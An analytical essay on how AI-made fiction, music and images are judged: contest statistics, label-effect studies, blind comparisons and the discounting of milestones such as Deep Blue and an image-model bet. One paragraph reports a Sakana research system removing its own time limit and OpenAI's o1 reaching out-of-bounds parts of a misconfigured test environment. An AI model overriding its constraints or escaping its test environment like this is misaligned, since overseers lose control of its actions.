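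Even a reliable difference would not show that AI caused it. The award is open to professionals, and an experienced writer who knows how to use a model might have won without one. Nikkei's rules for the round allowed only one entry per person, which prevented flooding, but an entrant could still generate a hundred drafts and submit the best. Yu reports that En Shijima, another winner, described working with AI as feeling more like "choosing" than "writing", which would mean the prize partly rewarded Shijima's judgment.

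It is also unclear how much the result depends on prose. At the ceremony for the 2018 prizes, a Nikkei executive said that the award emphasizes what to write over how to write it, according to Dentsu-ho. A model that can't write a decent paragraph could still help a writer win the Hoshi award by suggesting a good scientific idea.

Finally, people discuss this round because its result was striking. Among 20 contests in which AI made no difference, at least one would more likely than not produce a result this unusual.

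### Likelihood ratios for a win and for no win

The 4 percent is the probability of the result if AI made no difference. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that AI made no difference, which also depends on how likely the result would be under another explanation. The likelihood ratio compares how likely the result is under each of the two explanations.

If using AI doubled an entry's chance of winning, the 491 AI entries would count as 982 against 1,616 others, and each winner would have a 37.8 percent chance of being an AI entry. The probability of exactly three AI winners out of four would then be 13.4 percent, compared with 3.9 percent if AI made no difference, a ratio of 3.5. If "Genome Tower" is counted as a human entry, the probabilities of exactly two AI winners are 33.2 percent and 19.2 percent, a ratio of 1.7. How to classify "Genome Tower" depends on how one treats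 the name of an imaginary disease. Someone who began with even odds that AI doubled the chance of winning should end at 3.5 to 1 if they count it as an AI entry and 1.7 to 1 if they don't.

The evidence is usually weaker for a single prize with one winner. Suppose a contest receives 2,000 entries, 500 of them by AI, and the jury judges purely on quality. If the claim that the AI stories are as good as the human ones is true, an AI story wins 25 percent of the time. If it is false, and each AI story has a third of a human story's chance, an AI story wins 10 percent of the time. An AI win is therefore 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a human win is 0.83 times as likely.

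Real juries are less reliable than that. If half of a jury's choices are no better than random draws, AI wins 17.5 percent of such contests even when the claim is false. The table uses this figure and also shows what happens when people look at 20 similar contests.

| What people learn | If AI stories are as good | If they are worse | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI story won one contest chosen in advance | 25% | 17.5% | 1.43 |
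| No AI story won that contest | 75% | 82.5% | 0.91 |
| An AI story won at least one of 20 contests | 99.7% | 97.9% | 1.02 |
| No AI win came to light in 20 contests, when only one in 50 would | 90.5% | 93.2% | 0.97 |

A ratio of 1.02 would raise a 50% probability to 51% at most. With so many AI entries and juries, an AI story was almost bound to win somewhere, whether or not the AI stories were as good as the human ones. Someone who hears only that an AI story has won a prize usually has evidence this weak, because nobody reports on the contests where AI entries lost. A win in a contest named beforehand is stronger evidence, though its ratio of 1.43 is still modest.

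A loss also has a ratio near one when a win was unlikely anyway. The 2018 Hoshi round had seven AI entries out of 2,209, and none was among the 15 winners. If those seven had been exactly as good as the average entry, the chance that none would win was about 95 percent. If AI stories had no chance of winning, that figure would be 100 percent. The ratio is therefore 0.95, so the result was almost no evidence that AI fiction in 2018 was bad, although anyone could have formed an opinion quickly by reading the seven stories.

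Losing can be strong evidence when AI entries are numerous, allowed and openly declared. If the authorship of every winner were known, the probability of seeing no AI winner in the example's 20 contests would be 0.3 percent with AI stories that were as good as the others and 2.1 percent with AI stories that were worse. The ratio is about 0.15, enough to move even odds to nearly 7 to 1 against the claim that AI stories are as good.

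Few prizes have allowed anything like this, and the Hoshi award is about to end. Its committee announced on November 30, 2026, that the current round would be the last because the award had largely fulfilled its original role. Nozomi Omori, a former judge in the intermediate rounds, guessed that the rise in AI entries was one cause, according to TechnoEdge's *日経「星新一賞」が第14回で終了へ、AI作品も受け付けた理系文学賞に幕* (2026). The final round drew 2,725 entries, and its winners will receive their prizes in February 2027.

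## How judges rate AI work when they know its origin and when they do not

The judges at the Colorado State Fair gave Jason Allen a ribbon without knowing that a model had generated his picture. Nobody could check whether they would still have done so if they had known, but researchers have since run many experiments on the same question. In a label experiment, everyone judges the same work, and the researchers change only who they say made it. Any resulting change in the ratings is a label effect, which shows how much judges care about a work's origin. A blind comparison, like the one the fair held by accident, shows what judges think of the work itself.

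### Changing the author's name

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published 99 versions of an anecdote about an argument on a bus, each in a different style. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of them in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They gave GPT-4 a plain account of the story and a one-line instruction, and used whatever it returned. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the true names, and some saw the names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

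| Names shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

GPT-4 had a small lead over Queneau when readers saw no names. The lead disappeared when they saw the true names and grew when GPT-4's work appeared under Queneau's name. In a contest with these entries, whether the AI won could have depended only on what the organizers disclosed about authorship.

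One label named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other named a software product. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found an effect of similar size, but they ran the repeat only on AI models. Respect for Queneau may therefore explain some of the effect on people.

The labels changed the AI models' ratings much more than people's. Without labels, the models did not rate AI writing higher. But if a contest used a model to screen labeled entries, the model would probably mark down entrants who disclosed their use of AI.

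Raj, Berg and Seamans ran a much larger test of the AI label in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 16 experiments on poems and stories. In most of them, participants read a piece by ChatGPT and were told either that AI had written it or that a person had. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the experiments had 27,000 participants in total, and the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent.

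The last experiment used human work, presumably written without any help from AI. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, 1,572 people each read one of five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers rated the story's appeal 0.393 points lower when told that AI had written it, and 0.390 points lower when told that a person had written it using AI. They apparently made no distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted work. But the label didn't specify how much the AI had contributed, so the result doesn't show how readers would treat a novelist who disclosed using it for half a sentence.

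The researchers tried to shrink the penalty by describing the AI's abilities or presenting it as a tool, but neither had a consistent effect. They also tested whether giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture would increase the penalty. It did in one experiment, but not in two repeats.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for attributing a story to AI. The 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 under a human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author given.

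This result is compatible with the larger study. With about 80 readers in each group, the true gap between the human and AI labels could be from about −0.24 to 0.64 points. A penalty of 6.2 percent would be 0.29 points, well inside that range. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size. Raj and colleagues also found no meaningful effect at first, in an early report on short stories, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), which they withdrew in June 2024.

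A label penalty of 0.29 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation of the ratings in the smaller experiment, could reduce AI entries' contest wins by around 40 percent. One reader would hardly notice a difference that small, but only the best entry wins a contest. If the scores of 100 entries all come from the same bell curve, each entry has a 1 percent chance of winning. Lowering one entry's expected score by a fifth of a standard deviation reduces its chance to about 0.6 percent.

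### Why the penalty varies

Readers seem to reward the effort they think went into a story. When Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story, the typical estimate was 148 minutes under a human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. Readers who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, whichever name it carried. They may have valued the work they imagined, or assumed that a story they liked had taken longer to write.

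Raj and colleagues favor the explanation that work labeled as AI gets lower ratings because it seems less authentic. In every experiment where they measured perceived authenticity, the AI label reduced it, and the ratings penalty disappeared once they controlled for it. However, a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic, which weakens this evidence.

Readers' prior attitudes toward AI also matter. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story under Claude's name than under a human one, but this difference disappeared among enthusiasts. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide a strong reaction in some readers. Because a jury has only a few members, the effect of an AI label on its decision may depend largely on who they are.

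The evidence from music is mixed. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played excerpts of up to a minute to 178 listeners. All 76 excerpts came from the music generators Suno and Stable Audio. Listeners who believed the excerpts were film soundtracks rated how much they liked them at 3.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.88 among those who knew AI had made them. A third group, who had to guess whether each excerpt was by AI or a person, averaged 2.87. Perhaps suspecting AI lowers a rating as much as knowing about it, but the mention of films may also have raised the first group's ratings.

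After the researchers adjusted for differences between listeners, including their attitudes toward AI, the gap between the soundtrack and AI labels fell from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.43, so the original estimate could still be right. The choice of generator made a larger difference than the label. Listeners rated Suno's excerpts 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, which suggests that the quality of the music still affected their ratings substantially.

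Stammer and colleagues also review earlier music studies, which had conflicting results. In one series, an AI label made people like classical excerpts less but had no effect on electronic music, perhaps because listeners expect it to sound artificial. Stammer and colleagues' own experiment covered 15 subgenres and found no such difference. In two studies, experts responded less favorably to AI music than other listeners did. In another, on piano performances, the label's effect did not depend on expertise.

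*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments. Knowing that AI made a work had small negative effects on what people perceived and felt, and a moderate one on judgments involving knowledge and meaning. If the same is true of literature, a jury that debates what a novel means may be influenced more by an AI label than a reader who wants to enjoy it. The effect in visual art also varied with the viewer's age and the style of the art, and much of the variation was unexplained. De Rooij told PsyPost that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies and that galleries and museums were the next places to test it.

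People's ratings of a work may also differ from their behavior toward it. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College led an experiment in which 654 participants began a short story and could pay or work to finish it. They rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much for the rest. This was true even of the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more. A book disclosed as AI-written might therefore do worse with a prize jury than with buyers, although an experiment with one story is weak evidence for this.

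### Guessing the author

Judges who aren't told a work's origin can still guess at it. In the autumn of 2024, Scott Alexander showed readers of his blog 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked which ones a human had made. More than 11,000 took part. The median participant got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the two pictures most often chosen as favorites were both by AI. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious flaws such as malformed hands, so the test does not show how people would react to typical AI output.

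Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalyzed the answers of the 9,152 participants who had named a favorite picture and judged whether a person or AI made it. These participants called their favorite human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other participants called the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The gap was 22.1 points after the researchers adjusted for how human each picture looked to people in general and how readily each participant answered "human". It was about as large for AI pictures as for human-made ones.

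Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80 percent of that group believed a person had made it.

People may take their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a human made it, or they may enjoy it more once they have decided that a human did. A 2024 poetry experiment by Porter and Machery helps a little to separate these explanations, because participants rated each poem before guessing its author. Chen and colleagues looked at the 230 participants who had no information about authorship. Each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that a participant would call the poem human. Participants could still have suspected who wrote a poem while reading it, so rating first doesn't rule out the second explanation.

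In one experiment, five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 got higher average ratings than five by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky. Few people would conclude from this that ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Shakespeare. The participants were ordinary readers, which gave easy modern poems an advantage over one in Middle English.

Jurors who love an AI story are likely to assume that a person wrote it, so they are least likely to suspect AI in the works they most want to reward. They may also suspect AI when a human story seems mechanical, and rate it lower even though nobody has labeled it as AI work.

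### Trained writers against language models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most informative blind comparison of prose. For the study, 28 paid writers, nearly all from leading American master's programs in creative writing, imitated 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain.

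The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works. They used one output per author from each model, without choosing the best of several. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts. No writer judged a pair that included their own work.

| Test | AI excerpt chosen by trained writers | AI excerpt chosen by general readers |
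|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models | about 27% | about 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | about 29% | about 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The study mainly reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. After fine-tuning, trained writers preferred the AI excerpts for style 74 percent of the time, or nearly three wins for each loss. The corresponding odds ratio was 8.16, which can be mistaken for eight wins per loss. It is that high because it divides the AI excerpts' odds of winning, about 3 to 1, by the human excerpts' odds, about 1 to 3. The same arithmetic gives the approximate figures for the prompted models.

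*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) presents the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 general readers, and its figures for the experts look more dramatic. When the models had only a prompt, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of pairs. This figure is based on the majority vote of three experts on each pair, which can make a moderate preference look strong. If three judges each choose the human excerpt 73 percent of the time, independently of one another, at least two of them will choose it 82 percent of the time.

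Blind judging can detect a change in what a model does. The trained writers knew nothing about the fine-tuning, but they chose the AI excerpts about a quarter of the time before it and more than half the time after it. Nobody hand-picked the outputs, so the figures also reflect the models' ordinary work, whereas a contest entry may be the best of a hundred attempts.

However, the comparison was narrower than the study's title suggests. The human writers were imitating other authors, and they had 20 sample passages to work from, while the fine-tuned model had everything the author had published. The researchers excluded the authors' original passages because judges might have recognized them. The fine-tuned model wrote better imitations of Marilynne Robinson, a Pulitzer Prize winner, than talented young writers did, but this is little evidence that it could write as well as Robinson herself.

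### Experts and general readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked judges to explain their choices. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The trained writers looked at the narrator's point of view, the imagery and what details revealed about a character. They also quoted lines more often.

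The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers' agreement on writing quality was 0.41 for the prompted excerpts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. The figures for the 516 general readers were 0.08 and 0.12. With so many readers, their average preference is still a good estimate of what such readers like, but one general reader's choice is a very poor predictor of another's.

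The trained writers' close agreement does not prove that they were right, because they may have shared a taste as well as a skill. They had studied in similar programs, all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old. They were also judging work by their fellow students. Even so, they based their reasons on features of the text that someone else could check.

The prompted models would have lost before a jury of these writers but narrowly won a vote among general readers. Anyone who predicts that AI will write "as well as a professional" has to decide whose opinion counts. Because a bestseller depends on general readers and a jury judges the Pulitzer, a model could come close to one long before the other.

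The two groups may also have differed in how blind they were. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the higher a prompted excerpt scored on the detector, the less the trained writers liked it. But the detector separated human and AI excerpts almost perfectly, so this is nearly the same finding as the writers' preference for human work. It doesn't show whether the writers recognized the AI excerpts and marked them down for that, or disliked the prose.

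The frequency of clichés accounted for 16 percent of the link between the detector's score and the trained writers' preferences, and all three features of style that the researchers measured accounted for 25 percent. Some of the rest may be due to judges recognizing AI prose. In interviews after the experiment, one writer was "pretty horrified" at having been unable to tell which texts were by AI, which suggests that at least some of the judges thought they could. As people read more AI prose, more of them will learn to recognize it, and removing the authors' names will become a less effective way to hide which texts are by AI.

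### Tests from 2026

In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz by Stuart Thompson and Kevin Roose. According to the blog post *I might not be human, after all*, it showed readers five pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by AI, and asked which "sounds better". Chakrabarty and colleagues, citing the quiz in a later version of their study, say that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54 percent preferred the AI-generated text.

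With so many readers, the margin of error from sampling people is well under one point. Having only five pairs creates more uncertainty. If the AI's share typically varied by 10 points between pairs, five other pairs could easily have moved the average by 4 or 5 points, enough to remove the majority. The result also depends on the human passages, which Claude chose before writing its own versions of them. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that not all the human samples are especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would recognize one of them, which would spoil the blinding for that pair.

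Other recent tests ask people to identify the author instead of choosing the better work. For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), Tohar, Hayat and Leshem spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry through workshop-style exercises, criticism and revisions. It learned free verse but could not manage consistent rhyme and meter. They then had it write 30 poems and chose 18 for the test, mainly to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. The test also included 20 poems by established poets.

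Fifty humanities students and graduates judged six poems each. They labeled the human poems "human" 54 percent of the time and the AI poems "human" 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. With only 300 judgments, however, the true difference could be as large as 18 points in favor of the human poems. Tohar and colleagues point out that the test doesn't show that the poems have equal literary value. Readers can find it just as hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a bad poem.

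In a test reported in *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), 53 listeners heard one machine-made piece and one by Beethoven. Thirty thought the machine's piece was the human one, and 21 chose Beethoven's. The paper calls this a successful Turing test, but a single pair reveals almost nothing about the program's other pieces or how its work compares with Beethoven's best. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) warns that such tests risk confusing imitation with quality, and that their results can depend on which pieces the researchers pick and how expert the listeners are.

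Direct comparisons of songs are more useful. For *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners compared pairs of songs from several AI systems and human musicians without knowing their origin. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Songs from the AI generator Riffusion scored about 1,106, Udio's 1,093, human musicians' 1,033 and Suno's 1,014. On the usual chess scale, listeners would prefer a Riffusion song to a human one about 60 percent of the time.

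Suno and Udio songs from an older collection scored only about 900, so human songs would have beaten them roughly 70 percent of the time. Listeners could evidently hear the difference between the two sets of AI songs. However, the criteria included clear sound and a lack of distortion, and a polished recording of a dull tune does well on those. The LEAP forecasting scenarios require a song to match one from a major record label, which is a harder standard than matching whatever human songs a research team collected.

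### Short works and borrowed ideas

Almost all of these tests use works that take at most a few minutes to take in. FlowingData (2026) criticized the New York Times quiz for this, arguing that short passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favor human writers for now. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short excerpts as a fair sample of the voice and style that a longer work has to sustain. This is reasonable for prose style, but readers can't judge from a 450-word excerpt whether a plot is coherent or an ending works.

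Models can now generate longer stories, but reading them takes people many hours. *StoryScope* (2026) compares 10,272 published human stories with stories by five recent models, each of which wrote one story from the premise of each human story. The stories average 4,753 words, long enough for many prizes. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person around 19,000 hours, so the researchers used software to study the differences. Reading 30 pairs would take about 19 hours, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid volunteer but less than many prize juries spend.

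People also supplied much of the content in the prose tests. GPT-4 took its story from Queneau's anecdote, the models wrote each imitation from a summary of a published passage, and Claude's quiz passages started from human ones. The *StoryScope* premises came from human stories as well. Judges in such tests compare how well people and models carry out an idea. Novelists also have to find an idea worth 300 pages, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can do that.

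## How milestones are discounted after they are met

Even when nobody disputes that a machine won, people can decide afterward that the win meant less than they had expected. This happened after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### What people expected of a chess champion

In 1989, after winning two games against one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also "read the best books in the world", write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). He considered this impossible. Researchers had more modest hopes. Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, said in 1949 that computer chess had no practical importance but might "act as a wedge in attacking other problems of greater significance". Many early AI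 researchers hoped that it would help explain vision and language.

These hopes depended on how a machine would have to play. Shannon described a program that would examine every position it could reach within a given number of moves, but he thought it would be too slow to be practical. If so, a winning machine would need something like a master's judgment. In 1938 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that the best players examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but were better at picking out the few moves worth examining.

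Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million moves a second. It could do none of the other things on Kasparov's list, and Hoekenga wrote in 2007 that no other computer could do them either. People concluded that chess had been a poor test of intelligence.

Kasparov's first complaint about Deep Blue was that it played too much like a person. In the second game he offered a pawn that he expected the computer to take, but it continued its attack instead. This looked so human that he later hinted a person had secretly helped it, though Hoekenga found no real evidence of that. The complaint that lasted was that Deep Blue didn't play enough like a person.

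### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Scott Alexander gives several examples in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a September 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. One involves Winograd schemas, ambiguous sentences in which a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. In the 2010s, several AI scientists said that no machine would solve these without true understanding. When a language model solved them, some suggested that it had seen the examples in training. Alexander accepts that this may have been true, but as far as he knows, nobody still says that such models can't handle pronouns, and nobody treats that skill as the essence of intellect.

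Alexander offers three explanations for why people discount milestones after they are met. Intelligence may be easier to imitate than people thought, or people may be too proud to admit that machines have it. Intelligence may also consist entirely of parts that don't look intelligent, so that any example seems unimpressive once somebody explains how it works. Alexander thinks there is some truth in all three but leans toward the last. He adds that a single advance tends to feel like a trick, but a long series of them makes the critics seem to be changing their standards.

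Passing several tests can be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing any one of them. Suppose a machine with general intelligence is 1.5 times as likely to pass each of six tests as a machine without it. Each pass is weak evidence, but if one machine passes all six and the results are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5⁶, or about 11. The ratio would be lower if a single trick, such as imitating training text, explained all the passes. The calculation also doesn't apply to a chess computer and a separate poetry program, since neither passes the other's test.

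People sometimes have second thoughts about a milestone for reasons other than pride. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes predicting that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a series of theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous. The forecaster had been ready to admit a mistake, and so had no motive to belittle AI.

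Alexander sees the same pattern with signs of danger. In 2010, he writes, people would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to users, did things its makers didn't want, edited its own code to gain power or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 he had an unexciting example of each. A system from the Japanese company Sakana, built to write research papers, had removed its own time limit. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case, explained that the system's coding tool prompts a model to fix errors, and removing the limit fixed the error. OpenAI's o1 model got around a badly configured hacking test by using a part of the computer that should have been out of reach. But its testers had told it to hack into a file, and OpenAI called the behavior benign.

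Alexander can't say these explanations are wrong. He worries that a similar one will be available every time, so nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it.

### A computer's Bach

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter responded to a machine's success by questioning his own beliefs about music. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had speculated that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as a person's. He made an exception for forgeries, meaning shallow imitations of earlier styles.

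In October 1997 he presided over a contest at the University of Oregon. Sullivan (1997), in *Music*, quotes a New York Times report on it. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces. One was by Bach, and one was by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The third was by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that analyzed famous composers' works and imitated them. The audience took EMI's piece for genuine Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

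Hofstadter called EMI "the most thought-provoking project in artificial intelligence" he had ever come across, although he could have dismissed a single successful imitation as a forgery and left his theory as it was. He said EMI raised the question of where great works of art come from and how much depth they really have.

People said something similar about chess, that it may need less than they had thought. But Hofstadter was willing to apply the conclusion to music he admired, and he conceded more than his 1979 wording required.

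### Alexander's bet with Vitor

In June 2022, Alexander and one of his readers wrote down their disagreement about AI image generation unusually precisely. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, an image generator that usually drew the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such errors. The reader, who went by Vitor, thought the errors showed that DALL-E 2 lacked "an actual internal world model" and would be extremely hard to fix.

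Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model they could get access to, with Alexander deciding which model that was. The prompts called for:

- stained glass showing a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
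- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of the astronaut and the fox
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

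These terms are much more exact than "Pulitzer-caliber", though a person still has to judge borderline cases, such as whether an orange ball counts as red. They are also easier to meet than they look. A model that gets 10 percent of its images right has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a given prompt, which gives it a 77 percent chance of passing three or more of the five prompts.

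In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts on Imagen, which the public could not use. Google had barred Imagen from depicting people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He passed the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. He admitted that the last picture was only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", recognizable by a little hat, but made allowances because the original bet had not asked for a robot. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, failing it on the same prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside.

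Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI had ten evaluators judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The evaluators split five to five over the best llama picture because the bell looked like a globe on the llama's rump. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

The evaluators also compared new DALL-E 2 pictures with Imagen's without knowing which model had made them. Alexander had failed DALL-E 2 and passed Imagen on the farmer prompt, but the evaluators slightly preferred DALL-E 2's pictures for it. He had been judging his own bet, and his standard had shifted in his favor.

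Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that the test had five homemade questions with ten tries at each, and that Alexander tried several models and celebrated the best result. He pointed to Winoground, a test in which a model has to match pairs of images with captions that use the same words in a different order. By his account, it had 1,600 items, people scored about 90 percent, and no model in the original study did much better than chance. He also compared three successes out of five to coin tosses. That comparison goes too far, because a random picture almost never shows a cat in a top hat.

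Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The table shows how the grades changed over the three years.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022, same pictures | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
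| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The January 2024 grading settled a separate forecast, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). The question specified "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and the forecast stood at 90 percent. But when Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, both fell short, DALL-E 3 by one prompt. In one picture the fox wore lipstick, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding it. The forecasters may have been right about how fast image models would improve but misjudged how strict Chen would be.

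Graders also differed over Google's Imagen 3. A reader who ran the test for *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* was satisfied with the fox picture, while Alexander, apparently looking at the same results, saw no lipstick.

GPT-4o ended the argument over the bet by passing all five prompts, each on the first try. A model that got 10 percent of its images right would do that once in 100,000 attempts, and one that got half right would do it once in 32. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the ball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Some readers still called it orange, and one complained that the lead lines in the stained glass didn't join up. But Alexander needed only three passes, so a judge could have rejected any two pictures without changing the outcome. In 2022 he had claimed exactly three, so one doubtful picture was enough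 to undo the claim.

Vitor conceded, writing in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the examples had been "a bit too easy" and that he would have won a two-year bet. He also said that he had never agreed to the robots and that Alexander had announced a victory in 2022 without asking him. In the blog's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander acknowledged that he had shifted the terms slightly and made all his announcements without consulting Vitor, and he apologized.

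In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its described parts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He also argued that the bet's prompts could have entered the training data, since they had been public for three years.

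Alexander replied that GPT-4o did well on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had found one such prompt, which put a scientist in a nightclub and had a red basketball resting on the blue frisbee in the scientist's hands. Training on the five prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The failures Marcus found are still good evidence against mastery, since a few failures on simple requests can disprove a general claim that a few successes can't prove.

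### A milestone or a failure of reading

In May 2026, people drew opposite conclusions from the claim that a model had written Jamir Nazir's prizewinning Commonwealth story. According to NDTV, the writer Nabeel Qureshi called the win a milestone for AI, but also said the story was full of "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and other obvious markers of AI writing. These remarks are in tension because if the markers were that obvious, the judges may have read carelessly, and their verdict is weaker evidence that the story was good.

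In its own report, NDTV leaned toward the second reading and asked what it would mean if leading juries could no longer tell a writer's work from a machine's imitation. However, a juror who is poor at recognizing AI prose could still be good at judging a story's quality. Both readings also depend on the claim that a model wrote the story, which the organizers rejected after examining the writer's drafts.

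### Three questions to ask of an objection

Three questions help to distinguish a justified discount from a moved goalpost:

1. Did the critic state the objection before the event?
2. Would it also disqualify a human winner?
3. Does it name a result that would settle the matter?

An objection recorded before a milestone is met can't have been invented afterward to avoid admitting a mistake. In *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, Leslie stated his objections before any AI had won the Booker Prize. He argued that language models only imitate what people have already written, and that they have the words but not the experience of walking barefoot on grass. If an AI novel wins under a pseudonym in 2040, as he imagines, he can repeat these objections without being accused of inventing them in response.

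Leslie's complaint about imitation is weaker on the second question. When he presents the opposing case, he himself describes originality as combining existing stories, forms and styles in new ways. A jury that disqualified novels for this would also have to disqualify most human winners.

In a simpler example from Surge AI, GPT-3 continued a passage about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, by having the narrator speak fluent Spanish. Marcus counted this as a mistake because he expected English. Nobody would mark down a human writer for this, since many people in Trenton speak Spanish.

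The third question separates disagreements that evidence could settle from those it couldn't. For example, the scientists who suspected that a model had memorized the Winograd schemas could have tested it on new sentences to find out.

People who dismissed Deep Blue's win as mere search were mostly changing the standard after it had been met. In 1949 Shannon had called exhaustive search impractical, which is different from saying that a win by search would not count. Kasparov's 1989 remark covered any computer that beat the champion, however it played. A person who won by calculating 200 million moves a second would also still be world champion.

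Yet the people who dismissed the win were right that it implied little about the machine's other abilities. We already know that a human champion can read a book and hold a conversation, without having to infer it from their chess. A machine that plays chess well may have no other ability, and Deep Blue had none. The second question therefore works well for complaints about how someone won or how good the work is, but poorly for doubts about what else the winner can do. The questions show whether people are applying a consistent standard, but not who is right, because a critic can change position and be correct.

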